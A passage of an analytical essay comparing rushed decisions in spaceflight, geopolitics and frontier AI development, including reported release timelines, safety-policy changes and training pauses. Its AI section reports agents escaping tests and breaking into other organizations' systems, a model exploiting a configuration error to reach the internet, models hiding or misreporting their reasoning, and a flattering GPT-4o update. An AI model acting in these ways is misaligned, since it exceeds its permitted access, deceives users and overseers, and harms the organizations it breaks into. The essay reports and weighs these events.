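Phillips (1968), the Apollo programme's director, wrote in the memo *Apollo 8 Mission Selection* that one crewed flight might not have uncovered every weakness in the spacecraft. A crew in trouble at the Moon would need backup systems that lasted three days. Nearly every system the crew needed to survive had a backup, but parts of the main engine did not, and the astronauts could not come home if it failed in lunar orbit.

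Engineers had fired versions of this engine 3,200 times, with four failures. At that rate, the burn to leave lunar orbit had a one in 800 chance of failing. The true risk may have been lower, because a complete engine of the current design had never failed to fire. The rocket's risk was harder to judge. It had flown twice without a crew, and on the second flight it shook lengthwise and some propellant lines broke. Engineers had tested the repairs only on the ground.

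NASA also kept safer options open during the flight. The crew could stay in Earth orbit if something looked wrong before they left for the Moon. Their outward path would bring them back to Earth if they didn't enter lunar orbit, so they could check the engine on the way before depending on it. As in the OECD's forest example, the agency delayed the step that was hardest to reverse until it had learned as much as it could.

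The decision still had weaknesses. NASA appointed its own review boards, and most of the executives it consulted worked for its contractors. Some supporters cited morale or the end-of-decade goal, which were irrelevant to the crew's safety. One contractor's executive preferred that the crew loop around the Moon without entering orbit, but NASA chose the riskier plan. As with the shuttle flights before Challenger, the crew's safe return is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

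### Soyuz 1

By the spring of 1967, the Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions. Soviet leaders wanted a space spectacular around May Day, in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. The plan was to dock two new Soyuz spacecraft in orbit and have two cosmonauts crawl from one to the other.

Soyuz had failed all three of its automated test flights, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on mission recordings, diaries and memoirs. One spacecraft blew up before it could land, another was still on the ground when an explosion wrecked its launch pad, and the last came down with a hole in its heat shield. A basic rule of the Soviet programme was that an automated flight should succeed completely before anyone flew, but most of the designers recommended going straight to a crewed flight. The programme had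 already taken a similar chance with an earlier spacecraft. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing, but a majority overruled him and at least two other dissenters at various meetings.

On 14 April, nine days before launch, technical chiefs reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft. The next day, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he wasn't fully confident but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch". As with Challenger, the launch would go ahead unless somebody made a strong enough case against it. In March, Kamanin had blamed haste for the deaths of three American astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire and claimed that the Soviet Union was not in a hurry.

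Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One of his solar panels didn't open and two sensors for steering the spacecraft failed, so controllers cancelled the second launch. When he returned the next day, the main parachute jammed in its container. The reserve parachute tangled with a smaller one that was still attached, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground.

The official investigation concluded that air pressure inside the capsule had squeezed the container around the parachute. At least four drop tests had not revealed the problem. Neither had the automated flights, because two never reached the landing stage and the hole in the third spacecraft let the pressure equalize. One more automated flight, the check the managers skipped, could have exposed the fault without killing anyone.

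According to The Space Review, the dissenters were right that Soyuz wasn't ready, but none of them suspected the parachute. Someone reading their objections after the crash could easily think the dissenters had predicted it. A rule that requires one complete success can catch a fault that nobody has thought of.

Popular accounts of the flight are much less reliable. Many follow *Starman*, a biography of the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. According to IFLScience, the book is the source of the claims that inspectors found 203 structural problems and that somebody listed them in a ten-page memo. The book also describes Komarov "crying in rage" as he fell. Gizmodo reported doubts that Doran and Bizony had ever met the KGB agent who was supposedly their source. Komarov is calm in the recordings, and the antennas he would have needed during the final descent were on the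 lines of the parachutes that failed.

The cause of the jam is less settled. The engineer Boris Chertok later reported a rival explanation, that technicians had left the parachute container open while baking a coating onto the capsule, which made the container's inside walls sticky. Some factory workers denied this. Vasilii Mishin, the chief designer, long believed that somebody had packed the parachute badly. If he was right, another automated flight might have landed safely and left the managers more confident than they should have been.

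### Differences that can be checked

The vaccine programme differed from Soyuz 1 in several ways that an outsider could look for in a programme that is still running:

| | Covid-19 vaccines | Apollo 8 | Soyuz 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | Two months' median follow-up | Apollo 7 had to succeed | A fully successful automated flight, which managers waived |
| Main way of saving time | Spending money to overlap work | Flying without the late lunar module | Skipping another automated flight |
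| Who could refuse | A regulator with outside advisers | NASA's own head | Officials under pressure from party leaders |

A standard set early is harder to adjust to fit a deadline. The FDA published its rule before it had the main trial results, and Webb set his condition two months before Apollo 7 flew. But the Soviet rule was older than either, and it failed because the people who wanted the launch could also waive it. An early standard therefore works only if someone is willing and able to enforce it.

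Money can buy factories, staff and larger trials, but it can't shorten a two-month follow-up period. Operation Warp Speed used money to shorten the work around that period. Boeing, by contrast, cut testing hours on the 737 MAX to reduce costs. Apollo 8 fits this condition less well, since NASA saved time mainly by changing the order of its flights.

Apollo 8 also fits the independence condition poorly. Webb could say no, but he was responsible for meeting the end-of-decade goal. Only the vaccine programme clearly met all three conditions, and even there the regulator answered to the same department as the programme.

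Three cases chosen for their well-known endings can't establish that these conditions made the difference. The vaccine makers were using technology they had tested before, while Soyuz was a new and troubled spacecraft. With so few cases, this difference in technology explains the outcomes just as well. Luck could also account for much of the pattern. If programmes like the two successful ones failed one time in four, two such programmes would still both succeed 56 percent of the time.

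A stronger test would select programmes under severe pressure without regard to how they ended, then compare those that met the conditions with those that didn't. Apollo would count as both a failure and a success, because the Apollo 1 fire happened under the same end-of-decade deadline as the first Moon landing.

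## What the record of AI laboratories shows

The leading AI companies are also running fast programmes, and nobody yet knows how they will end. That makes it easier to judge the companies' decisions without being swayed by the outcome, but there is much less evidence. After Challenger, a presidential commission could question the people on the conference call. Most of what outsiders know about testing at frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, comes from the laboratories' own publications or from staff who talk to reporters.

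Company documents are good evidence of what a company promised or admitted, although the company chose what to publish. Named witnesses stake their reputations on what they say, but some have a grievance and others own shares. Reports based on anonymous sources contain most of the detail about deadlines, but readers can't check how much those sources saw.

### Releases with a rival in mind

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, later reported that staff had 13 days to get it ready and that some executives feared rivals would release a chatbot first.

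OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported, also citing anonymous sources, that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google.

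The clearest statement from a named person came in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that his company would "pull up some releases". He didn't say which ones, or whether there would be less time to test them.

In April 2025, the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. By 2025, staff and outside groups were getting days, and some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. The sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had sped up the work and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

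Other companies faced similar pressure. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, based on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, describes employees who felt they couldn't risk falling behind in getting models to market. In a memo that February, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products".

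Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff at the start of December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, said the model had been in the works for months and that the code red had not determined the release date.

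### The release that OpenAI called a mistake

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and then published an unusually frank account of the episode. The update had done well in standard tests and users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call", according to CNBC.

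This is the best-documented bad decision in the record. OpenAI had the warning before the release and gave it too little weight. In its account, the company blames its choice to trust favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and admits that no test in the launch process measured flattery. It does not mention a rival or a shortage of time. An extra month might not have helped unless OpenAI had used it to build a test for flattery or had taken the testers more seriously. The company promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the numbers looked good.

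| Date | Decision | Evidence of a rival's influence on timing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Launch ChatGPT with 13 days' notice | Some executives feared a rival chatbot | Anonymous report |
| May 2024 | Launch GPT-4o after about a week of safety tests | Executives wanted to get in ahead of Google | Anonymous report, though the dates are public |
| January 2025 | Bring some releases forward | Altman's response to DeepSeek | Named testimony |
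| April 2025 | Give some o3 testers less than a week | Sources blamed competition | Anonymous report |
| April 2025 | Release the flattering GPT-4o | None | Company document |
| December 2025 | Release GPT-5.2 | "Code red" over Gemini 3, but an executive denied that it set the date | Reported memo and named testimony |

The only decision that OpenAI has admitted was wrong is not among those with a documented link to a rival's timing.

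### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Competition also changed the companies' written rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

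Anthropic had included a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic plans to delay only if it both has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. The company argued that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

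OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which is a public event, and the company has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing if it used the clause. Anthropic's condition depends on the company's estimate of its own lead, which is much harder to check. As with the grid company, a mistaken estimate of a rival could now determine whether the safety work gets done.

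Both companies published these changes, so they are well documented. They show that competition changed what the companies were willing to promise, but not that anyone released a dangerous model as a result. A promise that a company would have broken under pressure also gave less protection than it seemed to.

### Slowing down in 2026

Anthropic soon acted more cautiously than critics of the change might have expected. In April 2026, it refused to release its Mythos model to the public until it had safeguards for its most dangerous abilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software and write the code to exploit them. A source told Axios that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, so Anthropic's main rival was not about to release one to the public either.

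According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team that is well ahead can take more precautions.

The next round of restraint followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was also rewriting the framework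 because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI added used about 20 percent more computing power. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the break-in led to a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about safety.

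In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if everyone followed the safeguards in its risk report. The report also mentioned an unreleased "Model 2" that staff were already using heavily. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so withholding Model 2 is weak evidence of caution (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By the end of August, however, Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after disclosing that its models had broken into three organizations during tests.

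On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but restrict its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had good reason to watch each other, but the close timing doesn't prove that either changed its release date in response to the other.

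Later that month, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. During the pause, it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorized behaviour.

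| 2026 | What the company held back | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's public release of Mythos | Tests of its hacking ability |
| July–August | Some of OpenAI's training, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | OpenAI's release of Astra | The break-in, and tests that could not rule out "critical" abilities |
| August | Anthropic's riskier training environments, for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
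| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models, for about a week | A model's unauthorized internet access |
| September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |
| November | Anthropic's training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Anthropic |

Until November, the companies held back releases mainly because of test results, and paused training only after harm or an escape had already happened. Both kinds of decision are evidence that a laboratory in a race will sometimes stop, but the training pauses are weaker evidence of foresight.

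The restraint also had limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing the delay to GPT-6.1. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, that it now demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and that this slowed its releases. Seven weeks may have been enough to fix the problems in GPT-6.1, but outsiders would need the test results for both models to know.

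### The calls for pacing

Employees began pressing for a slowdown before their chief executives did so in public. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on accounts from a dozen employees at several AI companies. Nine people said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met after the Hugging Face break-in to discuss what to do. Many of them agreed that the industry was building AI too quickly. In September, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over the danger, and some employees urged executives to pause.

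In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) publicly called for pacing, citing, among other reasons, AI's extremely fast progress since about the summer. He wrote this two months after the Hugging Face break-in and less than two weeks after Anthropic described its own paused training.

Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories, according to two people at the meeting. The rivals' participation matters because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can settle into pacing only if each expects the other to join in. The Irish Times reports two obstacles to such an agreement: the companies feared it could break antitrust law, and Chinese developers had competitive models.

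OpenAI described the same difficulty in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. It said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it was making safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals followed. OpenAI was describing its own sacrifice, so the account may be flattering, but the company also directly admitted that rivals affect decisions about safety.

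### A six-week delay

Also on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had slowed down without waiting for its rivals. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and protect it better against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He calls the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it would be nearly half of a three-month gap.

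Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company won't use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable until 14 days after training ends.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. The post also points to better evidence than the essay, the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining "for more than a month" to guard against theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Because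 Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, it was less of a surprise in November than the headlines implied. Anthropic had also released new versions of Fable and Mythos earlier that month.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index provider was adding them to an index, so the rise doesn't show whether investors were rewarding caution or how costly the delay was.

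WPXI also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had access to the company's internal data and staff. If Anthropic kept up that pace for a year but lost six weeks of work completely, it would still make as much progress as in about 92 weeks at the old pace. The real loss is probably less than six weeks of work, since work on existing models continued.

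Some critics think the delay is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

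### What employees fear

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the restraint would last. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or given false accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

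Researchers and employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. She doesn't report how many shared that fear, and even a count would be weak evidence of how common it is, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

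In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees joined a public campaign for better whistleblower protection. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024) that his former colleagues were "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

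Not all of this testimony is about speed. When Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. That same week, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote that it was hard to let values truly guide actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. As at Boeing, competition may do harm by making a safe choice expensive, even when there is plenty of time to make it.

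By the autumn, much more money was at stake. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. They can recover that money only if customers choose their models over a rival's. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. Those investors have read the warning that safety work may slow the company down, but nobody knows how they would react if a rival pulled a year ahead.

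### What longer tests have found

The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests is fairly good. Different newspapers reported it in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI responded to the second report by saying that its tests had become more efficient, without claiming that they took as long as before. Nobody can show that the release decisions got worse without knowing what the extra weeks of testing would have revealed.

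A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. Suppose testers are equally likely to find such a capability on any day, and need 60 days on average. They would have a 95 percent chance of finding it in six months, but only an 11 percent chance in a week. If automation made them ten times as fast, their chance of finding it in a week would rise to 69 percent. Automation could therefore make up for much of the lost time but not all of it, so OpenAI's defence may be only partly right. Automated tests also detect only problems that somebody has thought of, and nobody had built a test for flattery.

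METR had about three weeks to evaluate o3 before the model's release in April 2025. It described its evaluation as relatively short and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model. METR was measuring dangerous abilities, so the results may have understated them.

GPT-4o is the closest case to a direct comparison. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the safety team worked 20-hour days before the launch and had no time to double-check its results, which suggested the model was safe enough. A later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion (the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour). Some employees thought that with more time, they could have dealt with this before the launch.

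But when OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o that August, it rated the model's persuasion risk as barely "medium", and its rules allowed the release of models with that rating. The model's written arguments were no more persuasive than human ones overall, although they did better in three of twelve cases. A full test might have changed the rating without changing the decision to release the model.

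Companies could supply much of the missing evidence by running the longer tests on models they have already released and publishing the results. If those tests rarely found anything that would have stopped a release, cutting them was sensible.

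## How rivalry between states shortens deliberation

When a government is deciding whether to attack another country, its rival may act before it has finished deliberating. The government also can't repeat the decision to learn what it missed, as a laboratory can repeat its tests after a release. Two of the best-documented examples of this pressure are the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the weeks before the First World War.

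### Six days in October 1962

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. His advisers met before noon and mostly discussed an air strike on the missiles, a wider air attack or an invasion. Near the end of the meeting, Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. That evening his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested a naval blockade as a middle course.

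Over the next few days, the advisers found problems with the air strike. New photographs showed sites for longer-range missiles, and the military wanted a larger attack. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. According to *Thirteen Days*, the memoir by the president's brother Robert, the advisers then split into groups, wrote up the rival plans and criticized each other's papers. Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October. The next day, his military advisers told him they could destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles. He announced the blockade on 22 October.

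The Americans had time to deliberate because they kept their discovery of the missiles in Cuba secret. Soviet leaders didn't know that Kennedy had seen the photographs, so they had no reason to act first. The Americans still faced a deadline, since intelligence officers expected the missiles to be ready within about two weeks.

The blockade also left open the option of a later air strike, which nobody could have undone. That December, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. He had an interest in praising his own deliberations, but his secret recordings of many of the meetings confirm that he initially favoured a strike.

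After six days of deliberation, President Kennedy still had incomplete information. The Americans thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 42,000, with nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October 1962 to withdraw the missiles. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had wanted an air strike, credited luck. He may have been right about the outcome, but on the evidence available the blockade was still a better decision than an air strike because it kept more options open at less immediate risk.

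### July 1914

In 1914, Austria-Hungary waited nearly four weeks after the assassination of its heir to the throne before it sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. It gave Serbia 48 hours to answer and refused a Russian request for more time. On the 28th, the German emperor read Serbia's reply and concluded that there was no longer any reason for war, but Austria-Hungary declared war the same day. The Russian tsar cancelled a general mobilization on the 29th. His advisers persuaded him to order it again on the 30th, arguing that delay would leave Russia unready if Germany attacked. Germany then gave Russia 12 hours to stand down. By 4 August, five great powers were at war.

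In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed documents that leaders of five European powers wrote during the 1914 crisis. As stress rose, the leaders wrote more about the shortage of time. They also saw fewer alternatives for themselves but believed their enemies still had choices. When both sides think this way, each waits for the other to back down.

Holsti's documents are better evidence than memoirs, but a minister who wants to blame the enemy also has a reason to write that he has no choice. Stress and lack of time increased together, so historians can't use the documents to separate their effects. Some historians, most famously Fritz Fischer, argue that German leaders wanted a war or willingly risked one. If so, another week might have changed little. Austria-Hungary's leaders spent much of the slow part of July preparing to fight Serbia rather than looking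 for a way to avoid war.

The July Crisis of 1914 and the Cuban Missile Crisis differed in much more than speed. Kennedy faced one main opponent, both sides had nuclear weapons, and he had recently read Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began. Both crises are also famous because of how they ended.

A larger comparison, *Decision Making during International Crises* by Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth (1987), offers some support. They studied 19 crises that the US government faced after the Second World War and counted signs of poor deliberation, such as failing to consider alternatives. The crises with more of these signs tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. However, David Welch disputed their scoring of the Cuban missile crisis, and knowing that a decision ended badly may make people more likely to find fault with it.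 The study also did not test whether an enemy's deadline caused the poor deliberation.

### The missile gap

A state can also hurry for years because it has misjudged its rival. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Analysts had few photographs, so they relied heavily on what Soviet industry could build. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap".

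In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the number at four, fewer than the United States already had.

McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. He defended the build-up as reasonable given the uncertainty in 1961. That defence is only partly convincing, because he had told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the administration expanded its missile programmes anyway.

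The grid company would make a similar mistake if it skipped its test because it overestimated its rival, but states react to each other for much longer. The American build-up left the Soviet Union far behind, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to catch up. The mistaken American belief in a Soviet missile lead may therefore have helped cause the crisis of 1962.

Assuming that a rival is slow can be just as wrong. In 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

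### Speed as American policy

The US government has treated AI as a race since 2025. In *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction, titled "Winning the Race", compares the contest to the space race (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025).

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, asks federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. It also cites Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order had required developers of the largest models to share their safety-test results with the government, but had not made them wait for approval. Revoking it therefore did more to reduce the information the government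 received than to save companies time.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, went much further. In a memo on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its leaders that "speed wins". The two documents affect different kinds of review:

| Document | Measure | Effect on deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan | Revise or repeal federal rules that hinder AI | Depends on which rules agencies choose |
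| Action Plan | Reconsider consumer-protection cases and past orders that "unduly burden" AI innovation | Could weaken checks on companies after release |
| Action Plan | Exempt more data-centre work from environmental study | Shortens review of the site, not of the AI |
| Defense memo | Be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | Limits the time for military testing |
| Defense memo | Let a monthly board waive requirements that are not in statute | Could remove checks case by case |
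| Defense memo | Make officials justify any refusal of the AI office's data requests within seven days | Puts the burden of proof on the person who refuses |

The memo requires leaders to eliminate "blockers" that inhibit rapid fielding, including those in testing, evaluation and certification. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Pete Hegseth, the department's head, as saying that barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks". An officer who asks for another month of tests may therefore have to defend the request against the charge that it endangers the mission.

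The effect of a 30-day limit depends on how much testing is done before it starts. If testers needed 60 days on average to find a dangerous capability, as in the earlier example of laboratory testing, they would have a 39 percent chance of finding it in 30 days. The department could improve those odds by testing models before their public release, and it will also have the developer's test results. But the developer's tests may not cover the ways an army would use the model.

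The Action Plan also includes measures that would improve decisions. The White House wants more research on how AI systems work and how to control them, government guidelines for evaluating them, and plans for responding when they fail. It also asks defence and intelligence officials to regularly compare American and rival countries' adoption of AI, and to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Better information about rivals is the obvious protection against another mistake like the missile gap, provided that leaders are willing to believe reassuring findings.

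### The case against delay

The US government mainly argues that delay would let China take the lead. In the Action Plan, the White House warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It also argues that if American companies fail to meet foreign demand for AI, other countries will turn to America's rivals. They might then depend on Chinese chips, models and standards for years.

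This is a good argument for building power stations and selling AI abroad quickly, but a much weaker one for testing new models less. In the same plan, the White House describes the United States as the current leader in data centres, computing hardware and models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, only a large lead gives a team room to be careful. A government that thinks it leads by only a few months may still choose to hurry.

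The military argument is different, because an army that fields a useful system late can lose soldiers or a war. In a memo, the Department of War concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't estimate either risk or define "alignment", which could mean how well an AI system follows human intentions or how well different offices agree. It also doesn't distinguish between software that sorts paperwork and software that recommends targets. Its seven leading projects include AI agents for office work and agents that support decisions up to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The office agents could easily warrant less than a month's delay and the combat agents more.

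### What China is racing towards

In a 2017 plan, China's cabinet, the State Council, also set the ambitious goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. But China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. It aims for adoption of AI agents and intelligent devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, across industry, science, public services and daily life.

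Some people believe China is racing to AGI. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed an American AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, although its report contained little evidence that the Chinese government had such a programme. Better evidence comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it his company's primary objective. The Communist Party's Politburo also said in April 2023 that China should take the development of *tongyong* AI seriously. *Tongyong* can mean either "general", as in AGI, or "general-purpose", as in a chatbot that does many things. In the same sentence, the Politburo called for attention to preventing risks.

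China's published plans fit a race to put AI into wide use better than a state programme to reach AGI first. The plans can't rule out a secret programme, and China's emphasis on use may partly reflect a shortage of advanced chips, so its priorities could change if it got more. An American official should therefore treat a Chinese attempt to reach AGI first as possible but unproven. Intelligence officers in the 1950s made the mistake of planning as if the Soviet Union were already building what it was only capable of building.

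China also requires checks that slow its companies down. Under rules from 2023, developers of many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register their models. Much of this review concerns politically unacceptable content and may do little to detect dangerous abilities. Still, the rules show that a government can compete in AI while requiring companies to pass a review before release.

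A joint slowdown by the United States and China would require China to trust American motives. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers in AI. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

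These statements are mainly about access to technology, so they are only indirect evidence of what Chinese leaders think about pacing. But their suspicion would be understandable, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped advancing today. Dario Amodei, the most prominent American advocate of pacing, has also argued for strict controls on chip exports to China. He may sincerely want both for safety, but a Chinese official could see them as one plan to keep China behind. An agreement that limited American laboratories first, or eased chip controls in return for verified limits, would be a better test of American intentions than further speeches.

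### The White House Accord

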